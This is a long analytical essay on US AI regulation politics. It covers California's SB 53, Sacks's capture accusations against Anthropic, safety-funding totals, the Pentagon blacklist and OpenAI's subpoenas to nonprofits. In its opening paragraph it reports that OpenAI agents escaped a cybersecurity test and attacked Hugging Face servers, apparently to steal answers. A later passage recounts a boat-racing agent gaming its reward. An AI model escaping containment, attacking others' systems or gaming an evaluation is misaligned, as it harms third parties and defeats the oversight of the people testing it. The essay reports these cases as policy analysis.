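The first big test of SB 53 went badly. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to steal the answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. This is because most kinds of critical safety incident, as the law defines them, require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the remaining kind requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

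SB 1047 would probably have covered the hack. It would have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if a model acted without a user's request, or if the controls on it seriously failed, and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now regards the narrower law, SB 53, as a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a tougher version of the law it once opposed. It would be odd for OpenAI to ask for this if the law mainly served to hold it back for Anthropic's benefit.

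People who work on SB 53 move between the state, the funders and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting the law into practice, notes its contributors' later jobs. Two of the writers have gone to Coefficient Giving, Cuéllar has gone to Anthropic, and another has gone to the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, has gone to OpenAI. These moves create many ties, but they are to both of the main rivals, Anthropic and OpenAI. The guide recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents, which would mean more scrutiny for Anthropic as well.

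### Copies in other states

Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quoted David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, calling Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that wants federal law to override state AI rules, says in *The $43 Billion Machine* that "the EA network" has begun copying SB 53 in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. The report's summary does not say who drafted those bills or who paid for the campaigns.

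Similar laws are spreading. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted them, and KPMG (2026) says Illinois based its law on the other two. But New York's bill was not simply a copy of California's, since it was already well advanced in July 2025, when Wiener was still expanding SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment treated the two bills, along with one in Michigan, as parallel responses to the trouble over SB 1047. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

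State legislators often copy one another's bills, usually with help from advocacy groups, so a national campaign by Encode or Secure AI Project would be neither surprising nor improper. To connect such a campaign to Anthropic, an investigator would need lobbying records showing that the company and the groups worked on the same bills, or drafts they exchanged. Anthropic says it prefers a single federal law, and in its endorsement of SB 53 it called state rules a "patchwork" that it would accept only because Congress was too slow.

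## David Sacks and other US officials against Anthropic and its allies

In the spring of 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. They put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main tax and spending package, and offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The White House backed the moratorium. Anthropic called it "too blunt", according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, and the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

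David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, came to blame mainly Anthropic for state regulation. But the company can't have had much to do with the Senate vote. It spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, according to Politico figures cited by Gizmodo, but that is too little to win over 99 senators. State officials from both parties had also objected to losing their powers.

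Anthropic also annoyed the people working on AI for Trump by hiring several people from the Biden administration early in 2025, according to Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. By June, after months of searching, the company was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, was Anthropic's head of national security by December 2025, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025).

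Companies hire former officials for their knowledge and contacts. But Biden's former staff had little influence over Trump's government, so hiring them was a poor way for Anthropic to win it over. Hiring them could explain Biden's policies only if they had shaped those policies in the hope of a job at Anthropic, and nobody has produced evidence that they did.

Sacks returned to the subject on 1 March 2026, in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group. He was responding to a 2024 interview with Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm had campaigned against SB 1047. In the interview, Andreessen said Biden officials had told him that AI would belong to two or three big companies, which the government would control and shield from competition. Sacks added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic.

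If Andreessen's account is accurate, the plan was very close to regulatory capture. But the account is one participant's memory of private meetings. A plan to protect two or three companies in those years would also have protected OpenAI and Google at least as well as Anthropic. Sacks's post did not name anyone who attended the meetings and later joined Anthropic.

By mid-2025 Sacks was also describing effective altruism's presence in Washington as an influence operation. That description claims that someone directed it, and a list of job changes is not enough to support that claim.

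### Jack Clark's essay and Sacks's answer

The quarrel became a public fight that October, after Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had opposed licensing in 2023, gave a speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it in his newsletter on 13 October. The speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), compares the public to children who see shapes in a dark bedroom. A child who turns on the light finds only a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark wrote that when people turn on the light with AI, they find "a real and mysterious creature".

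He gave several reasons for being afraid. AI had become more capable for a decade as companies added computing power, and he saw no technical obstacle ahead. Anthropic's newest model at the time sometimes behaved as though it knew it was a tool. AI systems were also starting to write parts of the code for their successors. As an example of what could go wrong, he described a program that he and Dario Amodei trained to play a boat-racing game in 2016, when they worked at OpenAI. The program earned points for hitting certain barrels. Its designers wanted it to win the race but had rewarded it for points, so it kept circling back to the barrels, crashing and catching fire, and never finished.

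Clark's policy proposals were mild by comparison. He wanted companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and others, and the public to force companies to share data about jobs, mental health, child safety and misbehaving models. He did not ask for licences or limits on open-weight models. But he wrote that a public crisis would give politicians "air cover" for bolder policies and that people should have ideas ready. A suspicious reader could take that as a plan to exploit a panic, though anyone who expects an accident would give the same advice.

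Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that its campaign for state laws was damaging start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

CNBC described the evidence Sacks offered that month. Amodei had compared Trump to a "feudal warlord" during the 2024 campaign and had supported Kamala Harris. Anthropic had published articles against the moratorium and against parts of Trump's policy on chip exports and the Middle East, and it had hired the Biden officials.

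Most of this shows that Anthropic's leaders disliked Trump or disagreed with him. Only the articles are about regulation, and the ones on chip exports fit the capture theory best, because tighter controls would hold back Chinese competitors. But Trump's administration rescinded a Biden rule on chip exports that Anthropic had urged him to keep, according to the Washington Examiner.

Anthropic's side replied that Sacks had no replacement for the state laws. eWeek quotes a response, apparently Clark's, asking whether Sacks had published any plan for the federal regulation he said the country needed. The question was fair because both sides said they preferred one national standard and disagreed about what should happen until Congress wrote one.

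Amodei's reply on 21 October was conciliatory. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) pointed out that companies that fall out with the administration can lose government contracts and influence over policy. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei praised Vice President JD Vance and Trump's AI plan. He wrote that Anthropic had hired Republicans as well as Democrats, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first term. He also wrote that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to stop selling to companies under Chinese control, and that it had given up significant revenue by doing so.

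Amodei answered the central accusation by arguing that harming start-ups would make no sense, because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. That argument applies to start-ups that build products on Claude, but Sacks's theory is about start-ups that train models to compete with it. Amodei's better answer was that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. A company trying to crush small rivals would not have suggested it. However, the proposal also shows that Anthropic helped shape the bill well before endorsing it.

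Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). He disclosed that his investment firm, Greylock, owns a stake in the company. Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply. None of them discussed what a particular rule would cost a start-up.

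Sacks denied that he was targeting Anthropic. When Bloomberg reported that his criticism had contributed to federal scrutiny of the company, he replied that the White House had just approved the Claude app for government use. His reply was reasonable in October 2025, when the government was an Anthropic customer and had not yet punished the company.

### The $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex"

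Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, had already extended the accusation from Anthropic to its allies in October, when he wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to sneak in rules for the whole country. In November, Sacks wrote that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

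Sacks took the idea from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who researches media coverage of technology and has long criticized AI doom predictions. She mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI, including university laboratories, nonprofits, think tanks and blogs. She traced much of their funding to a few donors connected with effective altruism: Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. She called Open Philanthropy "by far" the largest funder.

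The billion-dollar figure combines very different things. In a post on X, Weiss-Blatt explained that two earlier summaries of public data, which totaled $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so she added it to both totals.

| Summary | Without the Future of Life Institute | With it | The institute's share |
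| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | $500 million | $1,165 million | 57% |
| Higher | $883 million | $1,548 million | 43% |

Neither total reaches $1 billion without the institute's money, which came mostly from cryptocurrency that Buterin gave it in 2021. In the summary with the lower total, the institute's money exceeds everyone else's combined, so Open Philanthropy cannot be the largest source there.

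Much of the supposed war chest belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which is tied to Anthropic through Tallinn, one of the institute's founders. But the institute also organised the March 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months, which would have halted Anthropic's work too.

The $665 million also counts everything the institute received, whether or not it has spent it. The totals cover several years. Buterin's gift dates from 2021, and Bankman-Fried's giving ended with his bankruptcy in November 2022. Spread over five years, the lower total would come to about $233 million a year.

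Only part of that money could have gone to persuading the public. The donors funded efforts to study existential risk as well as to reduce it, so the sum includes technical research that few people outside the field read. The total does not separate spending on research from spending on public campaigns.

Some dollars may also be counted twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a charity, which passes $8 million to a laboratory, adding up what the two received gives $18 million, although the donor gave only $10 million. Funders in this field often give through other funders, and the Future of Life Institute makes grants itself. Weiss-Blatt's post doesn't explain how the summaries treat such transfers, so the size of any error is unknown.

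None of these problems undermines her most useful finding, that many organisations live on money from a few donors, which is good evidence that they depend on those donors. She also concludes that the movement is "top down", but the map does not establish that, because it records grants and not whether the donors gave instructions.

Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He blamed "propaganda money" for the American figure. The numbers match an Ipsos survey published in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which also found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. Those countries are about as wary as the United States, though the donors' advocacy has mainly targeted American politics. The American figure had also risen by about four points since 2022, while the donors increased their spending.

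Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers that the billionaires talk about. If the donors' money had caused the public's distrust, the public would probably repeat the donors' message. Sacks would have a better case if he claimed only that the donors spread the fear of extinction. Until a few years ago that idea circulated mainly among the people these donors fund, and their money must have helped it spread.

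Open Philanthropy replied to Roytburg that it believed technology had greatly improved human life and that it funded much work to speed up technological progress. It added that AI's risks were real and that leaders across the political spectrum recognised them. This answers the claim that it opposes technology, but the reply does not include how much it spends on shaping public opinion, which would have been more useful.

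### The Pentagon's blacklist

In 2026 the government went from criticising Anthropic to punishing it. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude for some time and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove every restriction on military use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind.

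On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created mainly with foreign saboteurs in mind. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

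The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He accused Anthropic of cloaking itself in the rhetoric of effective altruism, which he called "defective altruism". Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that his order, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia, which does business with the military, from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive.

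The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the second ruling.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252, which began as a 2010 procurement provision | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
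| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | The department won, two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's case poorly supported. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, who warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

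The majority in Washington thought the danger lay in future versions, which Anthropic would train and the department would need. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between obeying the Secretary and becoming a national security threat.

The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since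 2018.

The dispute reveals very little about AI safety funders. The reasons the California court quotes from Michael's memo are Anthropic's contract terms, its hostility in the press and an executive's questions about a military operation. None of them concerns Anthropic's donors or the groups they fund, even though Hegseth had put effective altruism at the centre of his announcement.

Anthropic's supporters in court came from well outside the safety funding network. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and TechNet, a technology trade association. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has taken Open Philanthropy grants, joined one brief. But civil libertarians and trade associations had their own reasons to fear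 a government that can blacklist a supplier over a contract dispute.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Officials criticized effective altruism again in September 2026, when the Pentagon posted its slogan against the movement. Michael called the movement's ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian", according to Forlini. Trump had just rejected calls for an international slowdown in AI development.

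Effective altruists are an easy target for a Republican government. About 70% of them lean left, according to a 2024 EA Forum survey that Forlini cites, and most are young, white, male and highly educated. But the label poorly described the people the government was arguing with. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose near-removal in 2023 many people blamed on effective altruists, joined Amodei in warning about AI that month. If those warnings make Altman part of the network, it can't be described as Anthropic's network.

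The campaign told people where the warnings about AI came from, but this does not seem to have eased much of the worry. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and hostility to AI appeared to have grown since the attacks began. These findings don't show whether earlier advocacy helped create the fear.

The attacks could still lead some legislators to see AI safety as a left-wing cause and refuse to meet nonprofits that take Coefficient's money. Some observers told Forlini they feared the attacks would destroy the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI.

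### What the capture theory explains

Sacks's theory has real strengths, since Anthropic has asked for rules that would hurt its competitors and still does. Quartz (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips for authoritarian governments and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic had just accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude on a very large scale. Both measures would protect Anthropic's lead. Amodei said that shielding AI companies from competition had never been his goal, but he would say this whether or not it was true.

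But Amodei proposed those measures as a better option than banning open-weight models. A ban would have removed a whole class of cheap competitors, so a company whose main aim was to suppress competition should have wanted one.

It is also unclear which companies are supposed to benefit. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) summarised Sacks's argument as a claim about rules that Anthropic "and a few other AI companies" could easily meet. In August, another Fortune (2026) article described the argument as being about rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. The earlier version is more plausible, because OpenAI and Google can also afford lawyers and safety tests, but it is less damaging to Anthropic.

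Sacks gave up part of the theory on 27 March 2026, after leaving his post as czar. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he conceded that Anthropic might be acting out of ideology, but said the result was still regulatory capture because permits for models and chips would keep newcomers out. This position is more reasonable than his accusation in October that the company's strategy was based on deliberately frightening people. If the motive no longer matters, the dispute is about how each bill would affect newcomers, and SB 53 does not require a permit.

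The Pentagon dispute is the hardest episode to fit into the theory. When Amodei refused on 26 February, Hegseth had already told him what the punishment would be. The defence agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1.4% of the $7 billion in annual revenue Anthropic reported in October 2025. The threat to Anthropic's business with other agencies and contractors was far larger. In court, the company presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

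Anthropic's competitors faced none of this. OpenAI and Google had apparently placed no such limits on military use, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. This is the opposite of capture, because Anthropic kept a restriction that applied only to itself and lost business to its main competitor.

Defenders of the theory could still explain Anthropic's behavior in several ways. Anthropic may have thought Hegseth was bluffing. It may have expected the publicity to be worth more than the contracts, and Michael's memo did accuse it of using the talks for public relations. Or it may have been betting on a friendlier president after 2028, which would also explain the Biden hires. Any of these could be true, but they were added after the theory failed to predict what happened, and there is little public evidence for them.

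The government was not consistently hostile to Anthropic, which makes the harm to the company harder to judge. In April 2026 senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, a model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence, and the National Security Agency began using it. By June there was another confrontation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led to the takedown of Mythos and another model, Fable. If Anthropic had captured its regulators, it would have been able to prevent the takedown.

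Anthropic's leaders seem to hold some commitments they will keep even when doing so hurts the company, and they also lobby for rules that suit them. This explanation is more likely than either side's. The refusal in February is evidence that their fear of AI is not merely a sales technique, but it doesn't show that every policy they support is fair to smaller competitors.

### What the accusers stand to gain

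In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks himself had kept stakes in hundreds of technology companies, at least 449 of them with ties to AI, while he was making AI policy. His disclosures classed many of these as software or hardware companies, even though they advertised themselves as AI businesses. The White House had given him ethics waivers, and he had sold some of his holdings. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that working for the government had cost him money.

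It isn't obvious that SB 53 threatened those investments, because the law doesn't apply to ordinary start-ups. Sacks's portfolio gives him a clearer reason to want cheap models, many open-weight models and a rising market for anything related to AI. The administration had a similar interest in the market because, according to Forlini, it feared that a slowdown would lower share prices.

The others in the dispute also had money at stake, so disqualifying people for having a financial interest would exclude almost everyone. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and Krishnan was a partner there before he joined the White House. Musk owns a rival to Anthropic, and Hoffman's firm owns part of Anthropic.

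A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Andreessen's story about the Biden officials is an example. Few people were in the room and he had a reason to remember the meeting in a certain way, so it makes sense to wait for a second witness. The same caution applies to Amodei's statement about his own goals.

Who makes an argument matters much less when the audience can check it. A licence would have the same effect on a growing company no matter who objected to it. Deborah Raji, an academic researcher who also wanted the government to deal with the harms AI was already causing, made nearly the same case two years before Sacks did.

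## OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI suspected that they were working with Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk was suing OpenAI, and each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders. OpenAI could therefore seek private records, whereas Sacks had built his case from job changes, public statements and grant totals.

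Musk co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with its other leaders. His lawsuit claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by turning into a for-profit business. In February 2025 he offered to buy OpenAI for $97.4 billion. The board unanimously refused, and the company called the offer a "sham bid" meant to interfere with its fundraising, according to Fortune (2025). In April OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims that asked the court to stop Musk's attacks on it, and in August a judge let them proceed. The counterclaims gave the subpoenas a legal basis, because any payments from Musk to nonprofits to attack OpenAI could help prove that he was harassing it.

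OpenAI already suspected that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had ties to Elon Musk. The coalition had backed a California bill that threatened OpenAI's restructuring. Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025) described a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer suggested that the coalition was echoing Musk's arguments in court. The coalition denied any link, and a shared argument is weak evidence of one.

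OpenAI had reason to suspect Musk of looking for allies, though. It told the court that he had approached Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, about helping to finance the takeover, but neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter of intent. Musk's approach probably explains why OpenAI also asked the nonprofits about Meta, which would otherwise be an odd company to suspect of backing AI safety groups.

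### Who received them and what OpenAI wanted

Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, identified seven recipients.

| Group | Why OpenAI might have noticed it | Known link to Musk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encode | Filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit; sponsored SB 53 | Says he never funded or spoke to it |
| The Midas Project | Published a long report on OpenAI's restructuring | Says he never funded it |
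| San Francisco Foundation | Asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets | Says it has no relationship with him |
| Future of Life Institute | Campaigns on the risks of AI | He gave it $10 million in 2015 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Campaigned against the restructuring | None known |
| Ekō | Campaigned against the restructuring | None known |
| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity | Backed the California bill | Denies any |

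Only the Future of Life Institute has a well-known financial tie to Musk. His $10 million gift is small compared with the $665 million in Weiss-Blatt's count, and he made it ten years before the institute's president, Max Tegmark, received a subpoena in August 2025.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, published the company's nine requests to Encode, which the blogger thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*. Several concern whether Musk helped found Encode, gave it money or coordinated with it on an open letter to OpenAI. Two of them also cover any coordination or communication with the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Zuckerberg.

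Other requests have no such limit. OpenAI demanded the names of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with amounts and dates, and all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it. While the legislature was still debating SB 53, OpenAI also demanded everything Encode had about the bill or its possible effect on the company. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology reportedly received similar demands about SB 1047 and AB 501, a bill that might have barred the restructuring, so the request about SB 53 was not an isolated mistake.

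None of the nine requests mentions Anthropic. But a full list of Encode's donors would have shown whether any held Anthropic shares, so OpenAI was also, apparently unintentionally, asking for evidence about the more common charge against safety groups.

### Kwon's justification

Kwon gave his reasons in October 2025, after Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote about the subpoena on X. That same week, Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Kwon said that Encode had been quick to support Musk in court and had not fully disclosed its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether it was collaborating with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He later said that other groups, some of them new, had campaigned for the same result as Musk, and that this raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating.

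Kwon's reasons for suspecting that a competitor was secretly paying for a campaign were weak, though such funding would be relevant. He found it strange that a safety organisation would side with Musk. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist whom thezvi quotes, replied that most people in AI safety were sceptical of the restructuring. If so, an independent safety group would be about as likely to file a brief against it as one that Musk controls. Delaware's attorney general also filed a brief in the case.

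Kwon defended the breadth of the requests as standard legal language that lawyers on both sides then negotiate down. Lawsuits often do start with a demand for "all documents", but the defence is weak when the recipient cannot easily pay a lawyer to negotiate. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the approach might suit a fight between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" for nonprofits. He added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees.

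Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, made the most detailed legal objection. He had worked with several of the recipients on a letter against the restructuring, so he was not neutral. Page accepted that the counterclaims gave OpenAI a right to relevant information from outsiders, provided its requests were narrow and had some basis. He argued that these requests were too broad and had no basis. Encode was not a party to the lawsuit and had only advised the court on a point of public interest, as nonprofits often do. Three of the other recipients he knew of had not done even that. Like Encode, they had criticised the restructuring, and according to Page all four had also publicly criticised Musk.

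He also said Encode's brief already disclosed its funding, but Kwon said the funding was not "fully disclosed". Both could be right, because a brief can disclose who paid for it without naming every donor to the organisation.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected to the subpoenas, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. He agreed that Musk was out to get OpenAI, but thought the company could fight him over things that were already public. He warned against OpenAI becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". His objection is stronger evidence than most of the criticism on X, because he took OpenAI's side against Musk and had something to lose.

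### What the recipients said it cost them

Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, was away when a process server came to his home in Oklahoma on 19 August. He later received two 15-page subpoenas by email, one for him and one for the organisation. He told Field that he would happily have said whether Musk funded him. OpenAI could also have looked at the group's tax filing, which showed less than $75,000 of income the previous year.

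Johnston objected to handing over the rest. His report on OpenAI drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and the open letter he helped organise had involved private information about its signatories, so the demand threatened the privacy of people who had nothing to do with his funding. He avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted, at least for a time. But every insurer he approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

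Encode had three full-time employees and found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that their free work saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The San Francisco Foundation was better able to cope, but Judith Bell, its chief impact officer, called the subpoena a "fishing expedition". She said the foundation had told OpenAI at a meeting months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise.

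The subpoenas may also have affected groups that did not receive one. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that many nonprofit leaders would talk only anonymously that week because they feared retaliation, though they may have been reacting to Sacks as well as to OpenAI. It is much harder to establish whether anyone at OpenAI intended to frighten them. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, thought OpenAI might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon did not offer that explanation and instead called the subpoena to Encode "a routine step in litigation".

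### The court's ruling

A magistrate judge objected to how much OpenAI was asking for, though people have sometimes overstated this. The judge had let OpenAI look into Musk's takeover bid, but reconsidered in August 2025 after "having seen the scope" of its requests. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported on 29 August that the judge had blocked further inquiry into the bid and any part Meta played in it, saying that it must wait.

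The order overlaps with some of OpenAI's requests to Encode, such as the one for documents about bids to buy OpenAI. It did not decide whether Encode had to reveal its donors or its work on SB 53, and no judge seems to have decided that. Calvin says Encode sent OpenAI a written objection and heard nothing more. There is no sign that OpenAI asked the court to order an answer, which it could have done if it strongly believed that Encode was hiding funding it got from Musk.

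### What the subpoenas produced

Kwon said in October 2025 that Encode's lawyers had "denied they had materials in some cases" and refused to respond in others. He added that the period for demanding documents had ended with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. His account roughly matches Encode's. The group said it had no documents about Musk because he was not involved, and that it would not hand over its other communications.

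A formal denial by lawyers is more credible than a denial on X, because a court can punish a party for hiding documents. But Encode searched its own files, and nobody outside the group checked them. Its refusal to answer anything else is not evidence of guilt, since even an innocent group would have good legal reasons to refuse.

Less is publicly known about the other recipients. The Midas Project withheld at least some documents. It is unclear what, if anything, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Ekō, the legal advocates and the coalition eventually gave OpenAI. OpenAI may have received documents that were never published, since lawyers often keep such material confidential.

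OpenAI could also seek the same evidence from Musk and his staff, who would have a record of any payment he made to a nonprofit. It subpoenaed two of his close associates, Shivon Zilis and Jared Birchall, and told the court in September that they were not complying, according to MLex (2025). They admitted delays in collecting Birchall's texts and Zilis's emails but said they were making progress. Musk's lawyers said he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

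Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026. On 30 April his lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way to much wider evidence about the takeover bid, according to *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026). By then the court had made texts between Musk and Zuckerberg public, according to The Verge (2026). The legal process therefore revealed contacts between two rivals of OpenAI, but nothing reported from the trial seems to show Musk paying or instructing any of the seven nonprofits.

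The verdict doesn't show who was behind OpenAI's critics, because the jurors never had to consider that question. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The judge then dismissed his case, and Musk said he would appeal.

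A letter Kwon wrote in April 2026, shortly before the trial, may be more informative. In it he asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for improper and anti-competitive behaviour. According to ArcaMax, he cited a New Yorker report that Musk had hired investigators to look into Sam Altman's private life. Evidence of a secret payment to Encode or the Midas Project would have strengthened the letter, but Kwon apparently had none. OpenAI has had good reason to publicise such a payment since 2025, so its silence is moderate evidence that it never found one. The evidence isn't stronger because so many of the demands remain unanswered.

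### What a list of donors would have shown

If Encode had given OpenAI a full list of its donors, with dates and amounts, the list could have revealed a tie to Musk or to a holder of Anthropic shares, and how much of Encode's budget depended on that donor. It would not have shown whether the donor asked Encode to file a brief or support a bill, and it could have missed anyone who gave through a donor-advised fund.

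A thorough search of Encode's messages with its donors would have been more informative than the absence of a leak, even if it had found nothing. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a full search would turn up an incriminating message in 90% of directed groups and something that looks like one in 1% of innocent groups. Finding nothing would cut the odds of direction to about a tenth of their previous value (0.10 divided by 0.99), while the absence of a leak, with the figures used earlier, cut them only to 0.7 of that value. This is the best argument for using legal process. It is also why partial refusals matter so much, since a search of only the harmless files would provide very little evidence.

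The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, defended the company's efforts as a way to expose conflicts of interest. People who want to know whether Anthropic's shareholders pay for a campaign should accept the same principle when the suspected donor is Musk. A legislator who hears from five groups would want to know whether one competitor funds all five. Small advocacy groups can also influence a bill, as Encode did with SB 53, and it seems reasonable to ask more of a group that sponsors legislation than of one that writes reports.

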